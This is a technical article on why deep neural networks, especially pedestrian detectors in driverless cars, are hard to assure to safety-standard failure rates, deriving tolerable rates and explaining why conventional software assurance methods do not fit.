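# Limits on Achievable Assurance for Deep Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Functions

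## Safety functions, assurance levels and neural networks

A driverless car must detect pedestrians, and only deep neural networks do this well enough to be useful. Their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers have no established method of showing that such a network misses pedestrians as rarely as safety requires. The same problem arises in aircraft and trains when a learned program performs a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can directly lead to death or injury.

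IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control equipment, defines a "safety function" more narrowly, as one that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) adopts this definition. Emergency braking fits both the narrower and the wider definition, whereas pedestrian detection fits the wider one because the braking depends on it.

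### Assurance, performance and safety

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will not fail dangerously more often than a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby define it similarly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), and add that later experience should very probably confirm the claim. They welcome recent work that has made AI components more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance because it does not justify a claim that failures will stay below a particular rate.

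A detector with good average performance can still fall far short of such a figure. Suppose a detector finds 99.99 per cent of the pedestrians in a large and fair test, and is then used in a car that meets ten pedestrians an hour in places where a miss could kill. On average it would miss one every thousand hours, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. This rate overstates the danger because many misses would do no harm, since the person may step back or the detector may find them in a later frame. But the more lenient of the road targets that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, ten thousand times lower.

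Assurance also differs from safety itself. A driverless car might drive a billion miles without killing anyone, even though its makers could not show in advance that it would. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some designs they class as unassurable "may deliver generally good behavior, but we cannot guarantee it". A lack of assurance is therefore not evidence of danger, but it matters because someone has to decide whether to allow the car on the road before it has a safety record.

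### The levels

Safety standards grade their requirements by how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), its automotive descendant ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and civil aviation has five design assurance levels (DAL). The table lists the levels of each scale from least to most demanding.

| Level | What places a function there | Associated rate per hour |
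|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Smallest required risk reduction | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures |
| SIL 2 | | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | Largest required risk reduction | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| ASIL A | Lowest combination of severity, exposure and controllability | No figure |
| ASIL B | | Below 10⁻⁷ random hardware failures (recommended) |
| ASIL C | | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | Highest combination | Below 10⁻⁸ |
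| DAL E | No effect on safety | No figure |
| DAL D | Minor failure condition | About 10⁻³ or less |
| DAL C | Major failure condition | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| DAL B | Hazardous failure condition | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| DAL A | Catastrophic failure condition | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The rates do not all measure the same thing, so the scales cannot be converted directly. The SIL figures in the table apply to functions in continuous or frequent use, such as pedestrian detection. For a function that operates once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 uses failures per demand instead. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, tells its customers that SIL 4 allows such a function at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands.

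An ASIL comes from a hazard analysis that scores how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avert it. A driverless car tends to score badly on the last of these. The ASIL figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out, and not software faults.

The aviation figures apply to "failure conditions", which are states of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a condition must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aeroplanes of the type, and no single failure may cause it. The 10⁻⁹ figure is a guideline for applicants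 who use calculations to help show that a condition is this improbable, and the FAA warns that calculation alone is generally insufficient.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of where the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways of failing catastrophically. If none of these 100 failure conditions is to occur even once in 10⁷ hours, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets fly many more hours than this, but regulators have kept the figure.

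Bloomfield and Rushby use a rougher scale that applies across industries. They call assurance weak if it can support a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest at 10⁻⁶ and strong at 10⁻⁹.

### Why software levels prescribe rigour

A software level such as DAL A prescribes how rigorously the developers must work. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, assigns no failure rate to a program that meets a level, so DAL A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

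This is because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can estimate the failure rate by running many of them. A program does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, which ISO/IEC define as failures that follow deterministically from some cause and that only a change to the design, manufacture or operation of the system can remove. Every copy of the program contains the same fault and fails under the same conditions, so installing a second copy gives no protection.

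Testers also cannot measure the failure rate directly at the strictest levels. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a manufacturer would have to run the system without failure for about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years, to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by observation alone. The FAA observes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical, because of the number of tests. It instead uses "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with the rigour set by the severity of a malfunction. DO-178C sets out this work as a list of objectives, such as reviews, tests and documents that trace each requirement to the code. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, counts 71 objectives at Level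 A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

Rushby points out a conundrum here. The objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels simply demand more of them, so why should meeting more of them make failure rarer? His answer draws on work by Bev Littlewood and others on the probability that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program cannot fail, so for a randomly chosen demand on the program

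P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

Rigorous development reduces the probability that software is imperfect, and testing puts an upper bound on the probability that imperfect software fails. Nuclear engineers assume that their protection software is imperfect, set the first probability to 1, and test until they can typically put the second below 10⁻³. Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, set the second probability to 1, and rely entirely on the quality of development.

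How well that works is less certain than the table suggests. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, but there had been one accident with serious injuries and several incidents, and he guessed that recent aircraft software failed at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He thought Level A may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴, with extensive system testing providing the rest of the assurance. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in deciding what the system should do, rather than to failures to verify that the program did it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Rigorous development therefore justifies some trust in conventional software, though nobody can say exactly how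 much.

Any pedestrian detector based on a neural network makes some mistakes on a large enough test, so the first factor, its probability of imperfection, is effectively 1. Any assurance must therefore come from the second factor, for which testing in the nuclear industry typically stops at about 10⁻³ per demand.

### How a neural network is trained and used

A deep neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. For a camera image, the input is the brightness and colour of every pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. A pedestrian detector typically outputs a set of boxes on the image, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle" and a score between 0 and 1.

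Training sets the weights. Developers collect a large number of images and attach the right answer to each. The training program starts from more or less random weights, runs a batch of images through the network and measures, with a formula called the loss, how far the outputs lie from the right answers. It then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. If f is the network, w its weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ the i-th image and its right answer, training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

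L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

After many rounds of training, the developers stop, test the network on images they held back, and usually freeze the weights. In the car, the network then processes new images many times a second without learning further.

Part of the assurance problem is that the loss is an average over the collected examples, so rare scenes barely affect it and uncollected scenes do not affect it. ISO/IEC note that a model is incorrect where the training data leaves out important cases, and that adding more common examples can steer it away from infrequent but real behaviour. The labels may also be poor, because training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them. Bloomfield and Rushby decline to call the data high quality for this reason.

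No document states how the network is to recognise a person. A reviewer can compare a conventional program's readable code with its specification. For the network, the nearest thing to a specification is the set of training examples, and the nearest thing to code is the list of weights, which nobody can yet read in the detail that assurance needs. Developers hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby find no strong method of guaranteeing this.

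### Perception and action

Engineers divide the software of an automated vehicle into perception and action. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the local model. It describes the road layout, the signs and signals, and the positions and apparent intentions of other road users. Action uses the local model, together with a "domain model" of how things move, brake and react, to choose a manoeuvre and then control the steering, brakes and accelerator.

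Perception and action present very different assurance problems. Action can also use neural networks, but conventional software can often check what they propose. Stopping distances, for example, follow from physics, so such software can compare a planned manoeuvre with them and reject it if necessary. That check is only as good as the local model it relies on. If perception has missed a pedestrian, the software will approve a path through the place where the person is standing. There is no independent source of knowledge about the street against which to check perception itself.

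On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the accident investigation, the radar classed her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, classed her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2, then alternated between the two until 2.7 seconds before impact. After that she was classed as a bicycle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle again. The sensors had detected something for more than five seconds, but because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading. The car used a particularly poor method of combining its sensor data. Developers now have better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

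### Safety cases and operating conditions

A developer who wants permission to operate a system usually has to write a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument begins with a top claim, for example that a car will hit pedestrians no more often than a given rate, and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The claim about pedestrians might depend on three others: that the sensors register a person at a sufficient distance, that the detector recognises the person, and that the brakes then stop the car in time. Engineers know how to support the claims about the sensors and brakes, but established methods do not provide adequate evidence for the claim about the detector.

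Rushby contrasts the safety case with certification against a standard, in which the developer produces the evidence the standard lists, but no one writes down the argument that this evidence is sufficient. Standards draw on a great deal of experience, but they suit products that change slowly, and a standard can require too little of an unusual system without anyone noticing. A safety case can fit a novel design exactly, which makes it attractive for neural networks, but it can also be bad. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

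The words "for a stated use" are essential because hazards arise from a system's surroundings. Safety is therefore a property of a system in its setting, not of software alone. For the same reason, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft. For automated vehicles, the stated use is an operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed and weather conditions in which the system is designed to operate. City streets have many more pedestrians than motorways, for example, so the choice of domain largely determines which hazards the safety case must cover. The car must also detect when it is about to leave its domain, and that detection needs its own assurance.

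### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

When one part of a system is hard to assure, engineers can broadly take two approaches, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as the ends of a spectrum. From the dependability perspective, engineers put as little trust in the neural network as they can. They surround it with guards, which are separate components that check its behaviour during operation and override it when it breaks a safety limit. They build at least the last guard by conventional methods. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance of the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis. A design's place on the spectrum depends on how much its safety case relies on the network itself behaving well.

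Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective. Conventional assurance aims mainly to keep faults out of a system, which requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible at present for learned components, so their designs tolerate faults instead. Engineers have long used a similar approach to fit commercial software of uncertain pedigree into critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed that it will be prevented. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the field has been moving from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI" and should go the other way.

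The case for guards is strongest where the guard itself needs no neural network. For example, suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft nears the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, regardless of the network's output. With such a guard, the safety case requires only minimal claims about the network.

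A car among pedestrians has no boundary of that kind. A guard must detect a person to prevent a collision, and without machine learning it can perceive the street only crudely, which is enough for emergency braking in some situations but not others. If the guard uses a neural network to see better, its own assurance depends on a neural network, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and conclude that systems like the self-driving car need both perspectives. Engineers would prefer not to rely on the network, but the safety case for a driverless car in a city has to take some credit for the network's perception and justify how much.

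## Working out how rarely a function may fail

The reliability that a safety case must claim for a neural network depends on how rarely the whole car may fail. No standard gives that figure directly, so an engineer identifies the hazard, rates its severity, sets a tolerable failure rate for the car and then allocates a share of that rate to the network.

### Naming and rating the hazard

Engineers state a hazard as something the vehicle does, rather than as a software error. Here the hazard is "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path". A missed detection could cause this, but so could worn brakes or a planning program that wrongly predicts where the pedestrian is heading.

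ISO 26262 scores each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means the car spends more than about a tenth of its operating time in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other people involved could avert the harm; at C2, at least 90 per cent could; at C3, fewer than that. The standard gives the resulting ASIL in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer if none is zero. A total of ten is ASIL D, nine is C, eight is B, seven is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

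Suppose first that an ordinary car is being driven in a city and its automatic braking system fails to react to a pedestrian. The collision could be fatal (S3), and pedestrians are almost always present (E4). But the driver is supposed to be watching the road and will usually brake, so an analyst might choose C1, which gives a total of eight and ASIL B. An analyst who trusts drivers less would choose C2 and get ASIL C.

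Without a driver, nobody in the car can brake, and although the pedestrian may jump clear, the analyst cannot assume that nine in ten would. Controllability becomes C3, the total is ten, and the hazard is ASIL D. The street and the detector are the same. The rating rises by one or two levels only because the analyst can no longer count on a person to make up for the system's failures.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied this rating to camera perception in cars at Levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale. A Level 3 car may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 car needs nobody to do so within its operating conditions. They gave C3 to a network that responds too late for the car to brake, because no driver could override it in time. They also gave C3 to misclassification caused by someone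 tampering with the scene, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. For false obstacles, which can make a car swerve or brake for nothing, they chose C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. That rating makes sense at Level 3, but not for a car with nobody at the wheel.

ASIL D sets no limit on how often a detector may miss someone. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that runs as its developers built it but misses a person has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such "functional insufficiencies". In its guidance to manufacturers, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) considers the methods for estimating the risk from hardware failures well established. For functional insufficiencies, it describes several ways to quantify the risk but recommends that manufacturers support the figure with qualitative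 arguments.

### A tolerable rate for the whole car

The usual starting point is how often people die when humans drive. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At an average speed of 30 mph this gives

(1.10 / 10⁸ deaths per mile) × (30 miles per hour) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

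or about one death in three million hours of driving. A car ten times safer would have a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. There is a more recent figure of 1.02 per 100 million miles, for the first half of 2026, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). But the first half of 2025 also came out lower than the full year, at 1.05, so the annual figure is the better basis.

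The calculation is not accurate to two digits. It covers every kind of vehicle and road, including motorcycles, which are far more dangerous than cars. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by a US transport research group, counts 5,758 motorcyclists among the 36,640 people killed in 2025, although motorcycles account for less than one per cent of the miles travelled. Excluding motorcyclists' deaths and miles lowers the rate only to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The assumed speed matters more, because doubling it doubles the hourly rate.

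Bloomfield and Rushby use the same method. They start from a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, set a target of one death per billion miles, and convert it to an hourly rate at 30 mph. The exact result is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to "around 10⁻⁷". This threefold difference does not affect their argument, but it might affect an assessor's. A car that only just met the rounded figure would be about three times safer than the average American driver, rather than ten times safer.

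The same number appears in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. A footnote gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation", based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The footnote presents this figure as something that "could be considered" when a system first comes to market, not as a legal limit. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

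The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March but left this footnote unchanged. It mainly adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under these rules, the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and the general requirement to define acceptance criteria still applies.

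The two figures of 10⁻⁷ match but mean different things. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a tenfold improvement on American drivers and then round the result. The European figure includes no improvement factor and, according to the JRC, comes from current, aggregated accident data. It looks strict to an American partly because it is based on different roads and vehicles.

Aggregated data can also be a poor guide to a particular service. In its comments on a draft of the European rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned that decades-old national figures for mixed vehicle types could set the wrong standard for something like valet parking. It wanted manufacturers to use recent data from the area and service in question. An hourly limit has a similar weakness, because the risk it allows per mile depends on speed. At a motorway speed of 60 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.17 deaths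 per 100 million miles. At 15 mph in city traffic it is 0.67, which is four times as many and not very far below the present American average.

### Which driver to compare with

All these targets compare the car with a human driver, but people disagree about which driver to use. The advantage of using the average driver is that governments publish the figures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes validating the tolerable risk with existing regulatory principles, such as requiring a system to be "globally at least equivalent" to human performance or to a system without machine learning. It applies the idea to underwater and ground robots rather than to cars. The drawback of using the average is that it includes drunk and reckless drivers, whom NHTSA counts among the leading causes of traffic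 deaths. A car that matched the average would drive worse than most passengers believe they do, and probably worse than a sober, attentive driver.

Regulators have mostly chosen the careful driver as their standard instead. In January 2026 a United Nations working party adopted a draft global regulation that requires performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). UN News (2026) describes the same standard in the common rules that followed in June. One of the legal texts, a draft UN regulation on approving automated vehicles, reached the Secretary-General on 28 July. Under the United Nations (2026) notice, six months must pass before the regulation counts as adopted, so adoption cannot come before late January 2027.

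No one publishes a death rate for careful drivers. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers are to take account of data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" where such data exist, but the JRC acknowledges that the indicative 10⁻⁷ does not take account of them. If careful drivers kill a third as often as average ones, just matching them in the United States would require about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the figure that Bloomfield and Rushby reach from a very different starting point. If they kill a tenth as often, it would require 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. An assessor who uses careful drivers as the benchmark has to estimate this ratio and defend the estimate.

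Herbert Diess, the former chief executive of Volkswagen, thought that even a tenfold improvement was "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he argued that 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby, who quote him from the company's website, find this more realistic than their own calculation, which ignores how the public is likely to react. They consider it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. As an example of public sensitivity, they cite an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi dragged the victim for several yards, and Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor initial response probably contributed. The JRC also lets manufacturers allow for the public's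 low tolerance of such crashes, and suggests that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

The table shows what each yardstick would mean for all driving in the United States, assuming a speed of 30 mph and 2025 mileage.

| Yardstick | Deaths per hour | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 36,640 |
| EU indicative criterion, and Bloomfield and Rushby's rounded target | 10⁻⁷ | about 11,000 |
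| Ten times better than average | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3,700 |
| 100 times better | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 370 |
| 1,000 times better | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 37 |

The last column helps explain Diess's view. Few companies would survive being responsible for 3,700 deaths a year, even if ten times as many people had died each year before. But a car that saves lives overall may deserve release even if the public would not tolerate the deaths it causes, and a stricter target also takes more miles of driving to demonstrate.

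Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the strictest targets match or exceed the requirements for commercial aircraft. But the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a single failure condition. Rushby assumes a hundred such conditions, which puts the limit for the whole aircraft at about 10⁻⁷ per hour. A target of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a whole car would be about 300 times stricter, even though one air crash can kill hundreds of people.

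A tenfold improvement on the average is a reasonable working figure, since it is stricter than the European criterion but does not assume an answer to Diess's argument. Using a hundredfold improvement instead would divide every figure below by ten.

### From the car to the detector

The network can be allotted only part of the 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, because a car can cause deaths in many other ways. Dong and colleagues describe a general method for dividing up such a target. Engineers first search systematically for hazards by asking what would happen if each function's output were late, wrong or absent. Then they draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Once each event has a probability, they can see how much each component may contribute. For a network that classifies images, Dong and colleagues express the resulting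 requirement as the probability of misclassifying a random input, drawn as it would occur in real use. They do not think a generic or fixed way of setting these requirements exists yet.

The table shows how a simplified calculation for the pedestrian detector might work. TRIP counts 6,529 pedestrians among the deaths in 2025, or 18 per cent, so pedestrian deaths get the same share of the budget. The last three assumptions in the table are invented, and a real safety case would need evidence for each.

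| Quantity | Assumption | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | Ten times better than the average driver | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Pedestrian deaths | 18 per cent of all deaths | 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Pedestrian deaths due to perception | Half; planning, brakes and the rest share the other half | 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Dangerous misses | One in ten kills somebody | 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Dangerous misses per encounter | Ten encounters an hour in which a miss could be dangerous | 3 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter |

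A dangerous miss here is a failure of perception to detect a person until it is too late to stop. On these assumptions, the tolerable rate is about one dangerous miss in 300 million encounters. The 18 per cent share for pedestrians is a national average, and a taxi that never leaves the city centre would need a larger one. A larger share would raise the tolerable rate per encounter, but the taxi would also meet more pedestrians, which would lower it.

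If the car has several kinds of sensor, the engineers can divide the last figure further. The JRC allows manufacturers to split a risk criterion into parts when the hazard arises only if several insufficiencies occur at once and these are to some degree statistically independent. With two fully independent perception channels, each could miss about one person in 18,000. With three, each could miss one in 700, a far more ordinary requirement. It is hard to tell whether the channels are independent, because darkness or an unusual posture may defeat all of them together. The JRC also warns against simply adding up the remaining risks, because they tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions, which an approach has to take into account.

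A rate per encounter is still not a complete requirement. "Detect pedestrians" has to become a statement of how far away, how well hidden and how soon. The text of Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex contains a derivation of this kind. It considers a person who steps into the car's lane, and calculates the shortest time to collision at which the car must still be able to stop. For a car with belted passengers the published values follow

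T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the car's speed, β its greatest deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the time it needs to begin emergency braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h, T is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. At 60 km/h it is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The car has to avoid the collision only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane.

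Perception therefore has very little time. The 0.72 seconds of visibility plus the 0.1 seconds before braking begins make 0.82 seconds, which is eight frames at ten camera frames a second. A detector that misses the person in all eight has used all of that time.

The regulation is simpler and stricter for pedestrians in plain view. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting anyone who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Neither rule sets a permitted failure rate. Passing tests on these rules does not show how often the car would fail in traffic, so the regulation has a separate criterion for the remaining risk.

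### From hours to camera frames

Developers usually measure a detector image by image, so it is tempting to convert the target to a rate per frame. At ten frames a second a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. If every error in a frame were dangerous, the target for the whole car would allow

3.3 × 10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 10⁻¹² errors per frame,

or one in a trillion. No detector comes anywhere near this. On the standard research collections of street photographs, good detectors still miss at least a few in every hundred pedestrians in reasonably plain view, and many more of those who are small or partly hidden. Developers can reduce the misses by accepting detections with lower scores, but the car will then brake more often for people who are not there.

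The figure of one in a trillion is much stricter than necessary. Most frames show nobody in the car's path, and many errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large, make no difference. If the detector misses a person in one frame, it may find them in the next, by which time a car at 30 mph has moved 1.3 metres. The conversion also implies that a camera with thirty frames a second would need a detector three times better, which is absurd because the extra frames give the car more chances to see the person.

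The danger is a run of misses long enough to use up the time for braking, and the probability of such a run is difficult to calculate. Suppose a detector misses a given pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and that eight misses in a row are dangerous. If the errors were independent, the probability of eight in a row would be 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. That is far below the 3 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter in the table, so even a mediocre detector would be good enough.

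But consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat, in the same light and against the same background. Whatever caused the first miss is probably still there a tenth of a second later. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the probability of eight in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.005. About one encounter in 200 would then end in a dangerous miss, more than a million times the target rate. To meet the target, the chance of a repeat could be no higher than about 12 per cent, which is implausible for two nearly identical images.

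Both calculations use the same average miss rate, but their answers differ by a factor of more than ten trillion because the errors cluster differently. A benchmark of separate photographs contains no information about this clustering. Developers would have to measure it on continuous recordings, counting encounters instead of frames, and the clusters that matter most are likely to occur in scenes so rare that the recordings contain few of them.

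Counting missed frames can also overlook dangerous errors in frames where the object was detected. In the Uber crash of 2018, counting misses at ten frames a second might have scored many of the last fifty frames as successes, even though the changing labels kept the software from tracking the pedestrian correctly. A requirement for perception therefore has to cover position, movement and consistency over time as well as detection, and each of these needs its own share of the 3 × 10⁻⁹.

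## Why the usual software safety methods do not fit neural networks

Because engineers cannot directly measure a failure rate as low as 3 × 10⁻⁹, they rely on rigorous development for conventional software. They write requirements, design the software, then code, review and test it, checking each step against the one before. They also check that the tests ran all of the code and that the code does nothing beyond the requirements. For a learned pedestrian detector, this process fails at almost every step.

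### Requirements

Engineers can specify a brake controller completely by giving the required pressure for every speed and pedal position, but nobody can specify "pedestrian" completely. A rule that pedestrians are upright and have two visible legs excludes someone crouching to tie a shoe and includes a mannequin. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people seem to learn these categories partly from examples. Engineers can easily write the requirement "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard, but they cannot refine it into a complete rule for which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian.

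*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. It traces the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. A driverless car has all three problems. Driving manuals, for example, never had to define a pedestrian because they could rely on the learner's intuition.

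Training data are a poor substitute for the specification that a neural network lacks. A specification covers every possible input, while a data set covers only its own examples. A data set also does not state what its developers intended. If it has no pictures of wheelchair users, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developers forgot them or left them out for a reason. Training does not verify the network either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out that training fits the model to the examples, so good results on them are to be expected.

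Partial specifications help a little. Salay and his co-authors suggest a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would remove some false detections. Developers can also specify the data, for instance how many scenes must be at night or in rain, and check that the collection complies. But *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), which draws on work at Bosch, explains that nobody can list all the properties of a street that matter to a camera. The specification therefore stays coarse, and a data set can meet it in full and still lack something important. Developers have to hope that varied recording picks up the details they did not think of.

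### Traceability and review

In aviation software, engineers trace every requirement down to the code that implements it, and all code back up to a requirement. The upward trace protects against unintended behaviour. If a reviewer finds code with no requirement, either the code should not be there or the requirement is missing.

This check has no equivalent for a neural network. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, notes that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to particular requirements. A single weight may contribute slightly to the detection of pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts, so deleting every weight that cannot be traced to a requirement would delete the whole network.

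Reviewers also can no longer build on earlier work. A programmer who corrects one line of code can usually show which functions the change affects. But retraining a detector because it missed a wheelchair user may alter millions of weights, and the developer can only find out whether it still detects cyclists by testing it again. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce structurally different networks even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an old safety assessment.

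Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the smaller processor in the vehicle, which creates another weak point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. This is probably the easiest of the problems to manage, because engineers can run the same images through both versions and compare the outputs.

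### Test coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a program does one thing above 60 km/h and another below it. If no test goes above 60, the coverage tool shows that the code for higher speeds never ran. Either the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. At Level A, DO-178C also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

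A typical detector has almost no branches of this kind. Its code multiplies, adds and passes the results on, and every image goes through all of it. Bezzecchi and his co-authors therefore observe that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A plain grey image would be enough. Because the measure is so easy to satisfy, it cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of data, as Cofer notes.

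In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero ("off") or a positive number ("on"), so testers could record which combinations of on and off neurons their tests have produced. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Even a tiny network of 300 neurons has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Salay and Czarnecki hope that other measures can serve the same purpose as code coverage. Any such measure would have to be finer than code coverage but coarser than counting every combination, and it would be useful for assurance only if somebody could show that higher coverage means fewer dangerous misses.

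### Small changes and unfamiliar scenes

Testers normally assume that a program that handles one input correctly will also handle very similar ones, so they can test one representative of each group of similar inputs, plus a few values at the group's edges. Networks that process images often violate this assumption. For example, a network can fail to detect a stop sign because someone has placed a specially designed patch in the scene (Abrecht et al.). Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

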